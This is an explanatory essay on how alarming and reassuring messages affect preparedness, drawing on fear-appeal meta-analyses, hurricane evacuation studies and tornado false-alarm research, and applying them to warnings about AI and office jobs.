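# Reassuring and alarming messages about AI, and whether workers and institutions prepare

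## How warnings are thought to work, and what counts as preparing well

A warning is a message about a harm that has not yet arrived, such as a storm, an epidemic or an illness caused by smoking. Since artificial intelligence (AI) became good at office work, some technology executives, economists and politicians have warned people about their jobs, while others in the same professions have told them not to worry. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied warnings since the early 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and they still disagree about how much good it does to frighten people. Their work bears on AI because a message about jobs matters chiefly for what its audience does next, especially whether they prepare. Preparedness means the actions people take before a harm arrives that reduce the loss if it does.

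An alarming message, or fear appeal, makes a harm seem more likely, larger or nearer in order to prompt action, while a reassuring message makes it seem less likely, smaller or more distant. For example, the head of an AI company might warn that software will do most of the work of accounts departments within three years. An economist might respond that accountants came through the arrival of spreadsheets and payroll software, and that most of them will come through this too.

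If an accounts clerk believes the executive, she might sign up for a course, or she might decide that nothing will help and stop reading the news. Her employer might pay to retrain the department, or it might stop hiring juniors and leave everyone else as they are. If they believe the economist instead, neither spends money on training, which is sensible if the economist is right but leaves them unprepared if not. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* describes the usual fear appeal as pairing a recommended behaviour with the very bad result of not adopting it, but the executive has supplied only the bad result.

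### Threat first, then efficacy

Researchers have suspected since the earliest studies that frightening messages can backfire. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the topic, turn on the communicator and reject the arguments, or forget and play down what they heard. Later theorists tried to work out who reacts defensively and who acts on the danger.

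Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. In his theory, a person who receives a warning appraises both the threat and her means of coping with it. To appraise the threat, she considers how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her, and weighs these against what she gains by carrying on as before. To appraise coping, she considers whether the recommended action would reduce the harm (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy), and weighs these against the money, time and effort it would take. She is most motivated to protect herself when she rates both the threat and her means of coping highly. A clerk may be quite sure that she will lose her job and still not study for a certificate, because she doubts that any employer respects it, because she doubts that she could pass the exam, or because the fee is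 a month's rent.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, puts these judgements in order, and *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes the sequence. People first judge how severe the threat is and how exposed they are to it, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can manage it. People who believe both try to reduce the danger, so the driver puts the phone away. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, and the driver decides that he, at least, can text safely. This is a defensive response, in which a person deals with fear by denying, avoiding or dismissing the message instead of acting on the danger.

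Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. It differs from denial because a fatalist may accept the warning and reject only the idea that acting would help. One experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic tested this possibility directly.

In Witte's model, a reassuring message acts at the first step by lowering the perceived threat, so the audience never considers what it could do. A sentence such as "most people who finish this course find work" may comfort the clerk just as much, but it raises response efficacy and leaves the perceived threat unchanged. People call both kinds of message reassurance, but under the model they should have nearly opposite effects on a frightened person.

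Witte and her colleagues also devised a simple way to predict whether someone will act on a danger or only manage their fear of it. A questionnaire gives each person a threat score and an efficacy score. The researcher standardises both, so that each shows how many standard deviations the person is above or below the group's average, and then subtracts threat from efficacy. Someone with a negative result is likely to manage the fear and not act on the danger. Suppose a firm's staff average 3.0 on threat, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 3.5 on efficacy, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A clerk who scores 4.6 on threat and 2.5 on efficacy is (4.6 − 3.0) / 0.8 = 2.0 standard deviations above the average on threat and 1.0 below it on efficacy, so her result is −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0.

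Subtracting threat from efficacy is informative only about people who already feel threatened. A colleague with average efficacy who scores only 1.4 on threat gets +2.0, which looks excellent, but he will do nothing because nothing worries him. And since both scores are relative to the group, the difference cannot show that an entire workforce has given up.

### What the pooled experiments found

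Several teams have tested these ideas by meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. They express effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of the four main syntheses, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, with an average *d* of 0.29. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) excluded attitudes, pooled 158 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.31. By the conversion both papers use, an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a response by about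 1.7, so if 20 people in 100 would have acted anyway, about 30 would act after the warning. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both papers, told PsyPost, in *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. She also said that the effect is still small and that fear appeals are not a panacea, which is consistent with it.

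Several details bear on whether the average applies to AI and employment. The participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples averaged about 23 years of age, and most of the messages concerned health. The effect was 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population and 0.34 among university students, though the margins of error overlap. Messages that recommended a single act, such as a vaccination, had a larger effect (0.43) than messages that recommended something people must keep up (0.21), and retraining belongs to the second group. Messages that stressed only how severe a harm would be did not reliably change behaviour, while messages that also stressed the listener's own exposure did. A forecast of mass unemployment that doesn't tell a clerk how exposed her own job is looks more like the severity-only kind.

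The same team found no benefit from raising fear from moderate to high levels. In the 21 samples that compared the two, the difference was −0.05, with a margin of error wide enough that there could be a modest effect in either direction.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that strong fear combined with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, and strong fear combined with low efficacy the most defensive responses. Witte's model implies both results. Bigsby and Albarracín converted the paper's figures for the effect on behaviour to *d*, which gave 0.26 for messages with response-efficacy statements and 0.25 for messages with self-efficacy statements. The conclusion about combinations is less well supported than those figures, because Witte and Allen reached it with an ordinary analysis of variance rather than the methods designed for pooling studies.

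Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that earlier reviewers had included too many experiments that could not test the theory. They included only studies that measured what people did and that varied threat and efficacy independently, covering every combination of high and low. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They advised campaigners to use threatening messages only after pilot studies have shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

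Two years later, Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They distinguished a strong claim, that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, from a weak claim, that such appeals are merely less effective. Their results supported the weak claim, with an effect of 0.43 in samples whose message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in samples whose message lacked one. They found no support for the strong claim and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

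The two results are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Peters and colleagues found no effect of threat at low efficacy, rather than a harmful one, so the dispute is over whether the effect is roughly zero or roughly 0.2.

The choice of studies could account for much of that. The larger review included experiments that compared more fear with less, and the reviewers then coded whether the message contained an efficacy statement. A message without one does not necessarily leave people feeling helpless, because they fall back on what they already believe. Someone who reads an alarming leaflet about tetanus, for example, probably knows that a vaccine exists. In experiments that manipulate efficacy, the low-efficacy group may read something much more discouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an HIV study in which some participants learned that infection is possible even with a condom.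 A review that groups messages that don't mention efficacy with discouraging ones will give a different answer about what fear does by itself than a review that includes only studies with discouraging messages.

The outcomes also differ. The figure of 0.21 averages attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and attitudes are easier to change than habits. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed the three outcomes separately and report consistent results. Six studies is also a small number. But the figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come from different experiments with different topics and audiences, so something other than the efficacy statement may explain part of the gap.

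Results varied widely between individual studies in the larger review. In an experiment on seeking help for bulimia, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 with a low-efficacy text and 1.40 with a high-efficacy text, but each figure is based on 22 people. A much larger anti-smoking study, with more than 270 people in each comparison, found effects of −0.01 at low efficacy and 0.81 at high efficacy. By contrast, an exercise study of 40 women found an effect of 1.42 for a warning with no efficacy message at all. The anti-smoking result probably deserves the most weight, and it supports Peters and colleagues because the frightening message had almost no effect, helpful or harmful, when efficacy was low.

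It is less clear whether a message should stress self-efficacy or response efficacy. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six meta-analyses and gave self-efficacy special weight. Bigsby and Albarracín coded the two separately and found the reverse. Fear appeals with positive response-efficacy information had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those without any, while self-efficacy information made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). However, only one of the 84 papers they used had varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, so the null result is weak evidence about whether self-efficacy matters. A year of evening classes also takes more skill than using a condom or logging out of a website, so a clerk may well need persuading that she can finish as well as that finishing will help.

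### Belief, worry, intention and behaviour

Researchers can look for a warning's effect on belief, worry, intention or behaviour. A clerk warned about AI may raise her estimate of the chance that she will lose her job (belief), become anxious about it (worry), say in a survey that she means to retrain (intention), or enrol in a course and attend it (behaviour). Only the behaviour counts as preparedness, and the other three can change without it.

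Most studies of warnings do not measure whether people act on them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles on frightening vaccination messages, only one of which measured behaviour. Researchers in that study showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated, although fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions in the other articles. Experiments on hurricane messages have a similar limit, since researchers often have to ask people about an imagined storm.

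Worry is also a poor guide to what people will do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of driving experiments, cites the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore for the view that an observer can know someone is afraid without knowing what that person will do next, which might be selling shares, checking the forecast or running away. Even the claim that fear is what persuades people is largely an inference, because only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review measured whether participants felt afraid.

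Intentions are better evidence, but they only partly carry over into behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that interventions which raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations raised behaviour by 0.36. Intentions stated in a survey about AI may carry over even less, because saying "I plan to learn new skills" takes no effort and commits nobody to a date. For an employer or a ministry, an announced strategy counts as an intention, and spending money and training people count as behaviour.

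### When preparing is worth its cost

More preparation is not always better. A clerk who takes a course she never needed loses the fee and her evenings, and evacuating a town for every squall causes problems of its own. Judging whether a message led people to prepare well therefore requires a standard for how much they should have prepared.

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when to prepare, called the cost-loss rule. A fruit grower should heat an orchard on a cold night when the chance of frost (*p*) multiplied by the loss that heating would avoid (*L*) exceeds the cost of heating (*C*). This means *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

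Suppose a course costs the clerk 3,000 and would save her 20,000 in lost earnings if her job goes. The course is worth taking if her chance of losing the job is above 15 per cent (3,000 / 20,000). At 40 per cent, it saves her 8,000 on average, which is more than it costs. At 5 per cent, it saves her only 1,000 on average, so taking it is over-preparation. Whether she prepared well depends on the chance at the time she decided, so if she trained when it was 40 per cent, she was right to do so even if she kept her job.

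Response efficacy changes the threshold. If the course leads to new work only half the time, the loss it avoids averages 10,000 and the threshold doubles to 30 per cent. A clerk who ignores an alarming message because she doubts the course may therefore be reasoning quite well, and a psychologist who scored her as defensive would be misreading her. The rule treats every unit of money alike, but a loss of 20,000 may mean that someone loses a home. That is a reason to act somewhat below the threshold, much as people buy insurance. The rule also doesn't help a clerk who cannot find 3,000 for the course.

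By this standard, a message matters when it moves someone's estimate across the threshold. If the clerk's threshold is 15 per cent, raising her estimate from 30 to 80 per cent frightens her a good deal but leaves the right decision unchanged. Lowering it from 30 to 10 per cent changes the decision. If 30 was nearer the truth, the reassurance has cost her about 3,000 on average, which is the 6,000 of loss that the course would have avoided, less the fee. Forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past nights, but nobody has such a record for jobs and AI, so it will often be impossible to say which side of the threshold a worker was really on.

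The clerk and her employer can also have different thresholds for the same course. Suppose losing her would cost the firm 6,000 in severance and recruitment, and retraining her would avoid that cost. The firm's threshold is then 3,000 / 6,000, or 50 per cent. If the chance is between 15 and 50 per cent, the clerk ought to want the course, but the firm, on these figures alone, has no reason to pay for it, even if both believe the same warning.

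## Hurricane warnings: hazard, impact and fear in the message

When a hurricane approaches the United States, forecasters and local officials usually have a few days to persuade people on low-lying coasts to leave. The main danger there is storm surge, the seawater that the wind drives ashore, and the surest protection is to evacuate before it arrives. Because few people dispute this advice, researchers have been able to concentrate on wording, testing whether people are more willing to leave when a warning describes the weather, the damage it will do or the chance that they will die.

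When Hurricane Rita threatened Houston in 2005, some people left who didn't need to, which made it harder for those in real danger to get out. Emergency managers call these unnecessary departures shadow evacuation. *Improving Coastal Storm Evacuation Messages* (Cuite, Shwom and colleagues, 2017) describes an ideal message that would persuade the people most at risk to leave and everyone else to stay home, which amounts to applying the cost-loss rule to a whole coast.

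### What a complete warning contains

Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen drew up a standard list in 1990, which Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*. A warning should state who is issuing it, what the hazard is, where it will strike, when, and what people should do. Each element should be specific, consistent, accurate, certain and clear. Suppose the National Weather Service announces that it expects nine feet of surge on the barrier islands by Wednesday evening, and that residents should drive inland before noon. That warning has all five elements. The executive's forecast about accounts departments has the first four but doesn't tell people what to do.

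Tweets from local Weather Service offices have little space, so guidance on what to do is easy to leave out. Researchers have tested different ways of including it, but they measured only whether people knew the right protective action before and after reading such messages.

Forecasters can also describe the danger itself in several ways. A hazard-based message gives the wind speed or the flooding. An impact-based message adds the consequences, such as damaged homes and closed roads. A fear-based message uses strong, personal language about the threat to the lives of people who stay. The UK Met Office introduced impact-based warnings in 2011, and the US Weather Service has also moved toward them, largely because forecasters and emergency managers believe people respond better when they know how the weather will affect them.

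### The survey after Hurricane Sandy

Morss, Cuite and colleagues (2018), in *Is storm surge scary?*, tested all three kinds of text in one experiment. In the spring of 2015 they surveyed 1,716 people online in coastal parts of Connecticut, New York and New Jersey that Hurricane Sandy had hit in 2012. Everyone read that the Weather Service expected a hurricane with winds of up to 130 miles per hour to reach their state in two days. Some read only about the wind, while others also read that evacuation zones would flood, with or without the term "storm surge" and a short explanation of it. Each person then read a low-impact or high-impact text, followed by a neutral text or a fear text that stressed injury and death among those who stayed. The researchers used every combination of these versions and assigned them at random. Everyone finished with the same text about how well evacuation works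 and how to do it.

Respondents then rated how likely they would be to leave, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

| Part of the warning | Version | Average intention to evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Wind only | 5.01 |
| Hazard | Wind and flooding | 5.14 |
| Hazard | Wind and storm surge | 5.02 |
| Hazard | Wind and storm surge, with explanation | 4.86 |
| Impact | Low | 4.84 |
| Impact | High | 5.16 |
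| Fear | Neutral | 4.87 |
| Fear | Fear | 5.15 |

The high-impact text raised intentions by 0.32 points and the fear text by 0.28, or about 0.16 and 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation was 1.95). Each text explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers. These effects are about half the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals overall, but very close to their figure for samples from the general population.

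The differences among the hazard texts were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected the surge texts to work best, since surge was the main reason to leave, but these texts did not make people more likely to think that surge threatened their homes. Respondents who read the explanation of surge rated their chance of getting hurt by staying at 4.12 out of 7, compared with 4.51 for those who read simply about flooding. Forecasters may therefore gain nothing by adding a technical term and its definition.

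None of the texts worked better on people who lived in a risky area or thought they did. About 38 per cent of the sample lived outside the surge zones, so a stronger warning of this kind would probably increase both the evacuation that officials want and shadow evacuation by people outside those zones.

People who read the fear text rated the information as slightly more overblown than those who did not (3.35 out of 7, against 3.17), a mild form of the defensive response that the extended parallel process model predicts. The high-impact text had no such effect, and neither text changed how reliable people thought the source was or whether they would trust it in future. On these figures, forecasters do slightly better to describe the damage than to threaten the reader. However, the high-impact text caused more worry and fear than the fear text did, so the labels are an imperfect guide to the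 texts' effects.

The experiment measured what an extra sentence or two adds to an adequate warning, so its small effects don't show that warnings hardly matter. Even the mildest version announced a major hurricane two days away, and the average intention was already 5 out of 7. Because everyone read the closing text about evacuation, the experiment also cannot show what a frightening text does to people who have no recommended action or doubt that the recommended action works. Workers who hear that AI will take their jobs are often in that position.

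The answers also shifted easily with question order. Each respondent considered four storm scenarios in random order. Those who saw this one first gave an average intention of 4.43, compared with 5.10 to 5.35 for those who saw it later. Answering questions about another imaginary storm first therefore made two or three times as much difference as the fear text. Because the order was random, it doesn't undermine the comparison between texts, but its effect is a reason not to treat a stated intention as a plan.

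### Surge, death and probability in Miami

An earlier experiment in Miami-Dade County, Florida, found larger effects and a larger drawback (Morss, Demuth and colleagues, 2016, *Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages*). The 255 respondents, all from evacuation zones, considered an imaginary Category 4 hurricane called Julia that might affect Miami within 48 hours. Each received a random selection from four short texts. One described a surge of four feet or more, reaching up to a mile inland. Another called the surge "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly" and warned that people in risky areas might die if they stayed and that food, water and power might be unavailable for weeks.

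Both texts raised the intention to leave, and the one about extreme impacts raised it more, by roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 10. But its readers rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable. This text both described damage and threatened the reader with death, two elements that the Sandy survey later separated. In that survey, only the threat made the information seem overblown, so it may well have caused these reactions in Miami too.

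A third text stated that evacuation was the most effective way for people in risky areas to protect themselves and their families. People who read it were less likely to think the information was overblown, but it had little effect on whether they intended to leave. Perhaps an alarming message seems less exaggerated when it also recommends a sensible action. If so, guidance is useful even to people who already know what to do.

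The fourth text put the chance of the hurricane's eye making landfall in the county at 55 per cent. When respondents read this along with other texts, the other texts had less effect on their intentions. The researchers suspected that people applied the percentage to everything else they had read. Someone who sees "55 per cent" beside a description of deadly surge may take it as the chance of deadly surge, although surge can hit the county even if the eye comes ashore elsewhere. Forecasters who give an honest probability can therefore reassure people by accident.

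Respondents with strongly individualist views, who tended to agree that the government interferes too much in everyday life, were less willing to evacuate and more inclined to think the warning overblown. On the researchers' fitted line, intention to evacuate falls from about 8.4 at the lowest individualism score to 5.3 at the highest, a much wider gap than any of the texts produced.

Some wordings may do better than the American ones. The Japanese randomised experiment *Can nudges save lives?* found that about 23 per cent of people who read a control message intended to go to an evacuation site. Five alternative messages raised that share by 8 to 16 percentage points. The most effective one emphasised that people flee when they see others flee, so staying behind may endanger neighbours. This differs from making the storm sound worse. The low starting point also left more room for improvement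 than there was among Americans facing an imaginary Category 4 hurricane.

### What people who mean to leave believe

Morss and colleagues later surveyed coastal US residents online about another hypothetical hurricane, to compare how well beliefs and feelings predicted whether people intended to evacuate. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, the strongest predictors were response efficacy, here the belief that evacuating would help, and the expectation of getting hurt at home. These explained far more of the variation in intentions than worry, fear or beliefs about the storm's wind, surge and rain. The researchers concluded that officials could get more people at high risk to leave by convincing them that leaving is likely to reduce harm.

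That is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between answers in the same survey. Someone who has already decided to stay has a motive to say that leaving would not help. The way researchers measure response efficacy is also a problem. The Sandy survey asked how likely it was that evacuating "would be effective to reduce harm to yourself and your family". A person who expects no harm may give a low answer even if she trusts evacuation in general, because she sees no harm to reduce. The high-impact and fear texts both raised scores on this question, although everyone had read the same text about evacuation, so the scores probably reflect beliefs about the threat as well as confidence in evacuation.

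Past behaviour predicted people's intention to evacuate better than the wording of the message did. In the Sandy survey, the 13 per cent who had evacuated before Sandy came ashore reported an average intention of 6.37, against 4.81 for the rest, a gap about five times as large as the effect of either text. They may have learned from the experience, or they may have been more inclined to evacuate in the first place.

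Studies of real storms have had similar results. Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues surveyed about 1,600 people some 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall in 2017, and again a month later. According to the National Academies' *Communicating Risks of Atypical Tropical Cyclones* (2024), the best predictor of who evacuated was having evacuated for an earlier storm, whether or not the person lived in an evacuation zone. Beliefs about the risk before the storm were also a strong predictor. About 40 per cent of participants were wrong about whether they lived in an evacuation zone, and about 17 per cent evacuated unnecessarily. An instruction to leave if you are in Zone A gives little guidance to people who do not know their zone. Silver pointed to a public message that told people to leave only if they were in a zone, next to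 a picture of the forecast cone covering the whole state.

*Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* also links threat to action. It covered 2,557 people on the US Gulf Coast, 36 per cent of whom had evacuated. Those who rated the risk from surge or wind as high were more likely to have left. The wording experiments depend on people's expectations about evacuating matching what they do, but *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a systematic review of 83 papers, found that researchers had less often examined how well the two match.

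### A field experiment with real warnings

Weyrich and colleagues used a Swiss weather app to study warnings of real rather than imaginary storms. Between December 2018 and February 2019, the app's users received wind warnings either in the standard form or with a description of impacts added, with the versions assigned at random. A standard warning of severe wind advised people to secure loose items and keep out of forests. The impact-based version gave the same advice and added that they could expect traffic disruption, damage to some buildings and roofs, and large falling branches. The researchers then asked users what they had done.

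Among the 1,426 people who considered the warning relevant to them, about 61 per cent had already adapted or cancelled their activities, 30 per cent planned to, and 9 per cent did nothing. Adding impacts to the warning made no difference. In a sample this large, an effect the size of the one in the Sandy survey would probably have shown up. People responded more to severe wind than to moderate wind, and more when the wind was close or had already begun than when it was over six hours away.

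Weyrich and colleagues inferred that feelings drive decisions in real emergencies. In their view, a standard warning of a nearby storm already arouses enough fear, while people who imagine a storm at their leisure weigh the extra details. Their data give this limited support, since users scored only about 2.1 out of 5 on the scale of negative feelings. Users who understood the threat and knew how to respond were also more likely to act.

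The timing result is weaker than it looks. The researchers scored behaviour from 1 to 5, and people who had already adapted their activities scored higher than people who still planned to cancel theirs. Users who read the warning the evening before would often have had no chance to act yet, so a lower score does not show that they would do less in the end. The researchers also did not randomise when users read the warning. They did randomise the impact wording, so the finding that it made no difference is more reliable. Still, that finding concerns ordinary winter wind, a few added phrases and self-reported actions by people who had chosen to install a weather app. Both versions of the warning also contained advice, which most European weather services leave out of their standard warnings. Describing impacts might have more effect where people would otherwise have to work out what a wind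 speed means for their plans.

Whether frightening language is useful may also depend on the level of danger. *Fear Language in a Warning Is Beneficial to Risk Perception in Lower-Risk Situations* reports two experiments that put such language in the recommendation, whereas earlier studies had used it to describe the storm. In the second, participants judged a hurricane at three points as its strength changed, and fear language had the most effect when the storm was weakening. This is probably because people who already regard a storm as deadly learn little from a frightening sentence, while those who have begun to relax may learn that a weaker storm can still kill them. That would help to explain the small effect in the Sandy survey, where everyone had read about 130-mile-per-hour winds before the fear text. The experiments again mainly measured how risky people thought the storm was, so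 they do not establish that more people would have left.

### Helene and Milton

Residents of Pinellas County, on Florida's Gulf coast, had to decide twice within a fortnight in autumn 2024 whether to evacuate for a hurricane. Helene came ashore well to the north on 26 September as a Category 4 storm but still killed twelve people in the county. Officials had ordered people in mobile homes and in Zone A, the area most exposed to storm surge, to leave. Before Milton struck on 9 October, they extended the order to Zones B and C. Grist's *When hurricane evacuation isn't an option* reports that officials told more than 5.5 million Floridians to evacuate, and that Jane Castor, the mayor of nearby Tampa, told residents they would die if they ignored the order.

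Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County*, surveyed about 1,320 residents the following year. Of those who answered about Helene, 67.5 per cent had stayed at home, but only 28.8 per cent had done so for Milton. About 85 per cent of the people who defied a mandatory order during Helene evacuated for Milton. The share who had expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community rose from 34 per cent for Helene to 79 per cent for Milton. The sample overrepresented women and white residents, and people were recalling their expectations after they knew the outcome. The county's count of people in its shelters also rose, from 1,946 to 11,942.

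Too much else had changed to know whether the mayor's bluntness made the difference. The order covered more people, and many residents had just seen what surge could do. Some said they regretted staying for Helene. Researchers at CrisisReady, a platform that tracks movement in disaster zones, used phone location data to study Milton, and the Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024) presented the data as a sign that evacuation orders and warnings had worked. Such data do not depend on memory, but they cannot show how much the wording contributed. Location and experience also matter. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* describes a comparison of the two storms in which coastal residents used to hurricanes were much more likely to travel out of danger than people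 inland.

Many of those who stayed relied on the storm's category. Among residents who remained in mandatory zones, 54 per cent during Helene and 60 per cent during Milton said they would leave only for a Category 3 storm or stronger. The category measures only wind, so a low one can reassure people even when the surge is dangerous. Cassie O'Connor, a doctoral student on the survey team, said residents take lower-category storms less seriously for this reason (Matson, 2025, *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging*). Other researchers have proposed a scale that also counts surge and rain. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* reports a pilot with 401 people, which gave initial support to the idea that the new scale raises evacuation intentions when a storm's new category is at least two points higher than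 its old one.

About 60 per cent of those who stayed in mandatory zones during Helene, and 68 per cent during Milton, trusted the local authorities to guide them, so distrust was not the main obstacle. Some people lacked the means to leave. A woman displaced by Helene told Grist that she was afraid of another storm but had to stay because she had no money to move. In the Sandy survey, respondents rated their ability to evacuate at 5.8 out of 7 on average, and none of the texts changed that rating, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a stronger warning would affect someone like her.

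## Warnings that did not come true: tornadoes, hurricanes and the year 2000 problem

Many of the Pinellas residents who evacuated before Hurricane Milton had just seen a warning about Hurricane Helene come true. Often, though, people take shelter or drive inland and the harm never reaches them. Forecasters have long worried that these false alarms teach people to ignore the next warning, a pattern called the cry wolf effect. Workers may come to ignore warnings about AI too, especially since some executives backed away in 2026 from their own forecasts of job losses.

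### Fewer false alarms, more missed events

Forecasters work from uncertain evidence, so they have to choose how likely an event must be before they warn. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, built this trade-off into a laboratory game. Students managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, which happened on 18 nights. A computer aid advised students to salt when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on the student.

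| Aid advises salting at | Hits | Misses | False alarms | No advice, no freeze | False alarm ratio | Cost of always following the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 0 | 38 | 4 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 2 | 29 | 13 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 7 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 53% | $70,000 |

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. With the threshold at 20 per cent, the aid advised salting on 45 nights, 29 of which stayed above freezing, so the ratio is 29 / 45, or 64 per cent. Raising the threshold to 40 per cent cuts the ratio to 53 per cent but increases misses from 2 to 11.

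Under the cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000 / 5,000, or 20 per cent, and following the aid did cost least at that threshold. Even so, nearly two in three of its warnings there were false alarms. When preparing costs much less than the loss, a high false alarm ratio doesn't show that the forecaster is doing a bad job.

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that the share of tornadoes forecasters warned of before they formed rose from 26 per cent in 1986 to 70 per cent in 2011. From 2013 to 2016 it was about half, and the share of warnings that were false alarms had also fallen. They concluded that forecasters had become no better or worse at telling tornadoes from other storms. Forecasters had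 apparently raised their threshold for issuing a warning after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 and official reviewers called for fewer false alarms. In their model, when about 75 per cent of warnings are false alarms, lowering that share by one percentage point reduces detection by about two points.

The Weather Service had earlier been more willing to accept false alarms. When it missed its false alarm target in 2005, NOAA, its parent agency, cited surveys in which emergency managers and the media called a higher ratio "tolerable" in return for longer notice and greater accuracy. By 2025 the Department of Commerce's Office of Inspector General found that the Weather Service had met its false alarm goal in 9 of the last 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and advance notice. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much false alarms weaken people's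 response.

### Do people stop responding?

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare tornadoes in areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

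This is the most worrying result in the literature, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons and Sutter had data on deaths but not on whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that their model did not capture. They also estimated that false alarms and shorter notice do about equal damage, so forecasters could not save lives by reducing one if doing so made the other worse. Simmons nevertheless saw merit in reducing false alarms when interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

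For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households in 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what people had done. People in counties with higher official false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. People's own estimates of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did.

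The 804 interviews supply only 17 official ratios to compare, because every household in a county has the same one, and the counties are as different as the Bronx and rural Oklahoma. In two of the counties, the latest warning had been a false alarm, and people there may have stayed put because they could see no tornado. The researchers also urged caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the decline. They surveyed about 4,160 people online in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched each to their county's official false alarm ratio. That ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a past warning. The estimates are imprecise, but they are in the opposite direction and hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported. Each percentage point increase in the false alarm ratio that people perceived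 was associated with about 1 per cent higher odds of having acted. A 2017 survey by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which Lim and colleagues cite, had found the reverse.

Among the southeastern respondents, 58 per cent agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44 per cent agreed that false alarms made them more critical of warnings. Both figures may be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger, perhaps because people who feel lucky have less reason to blame the forecaster.

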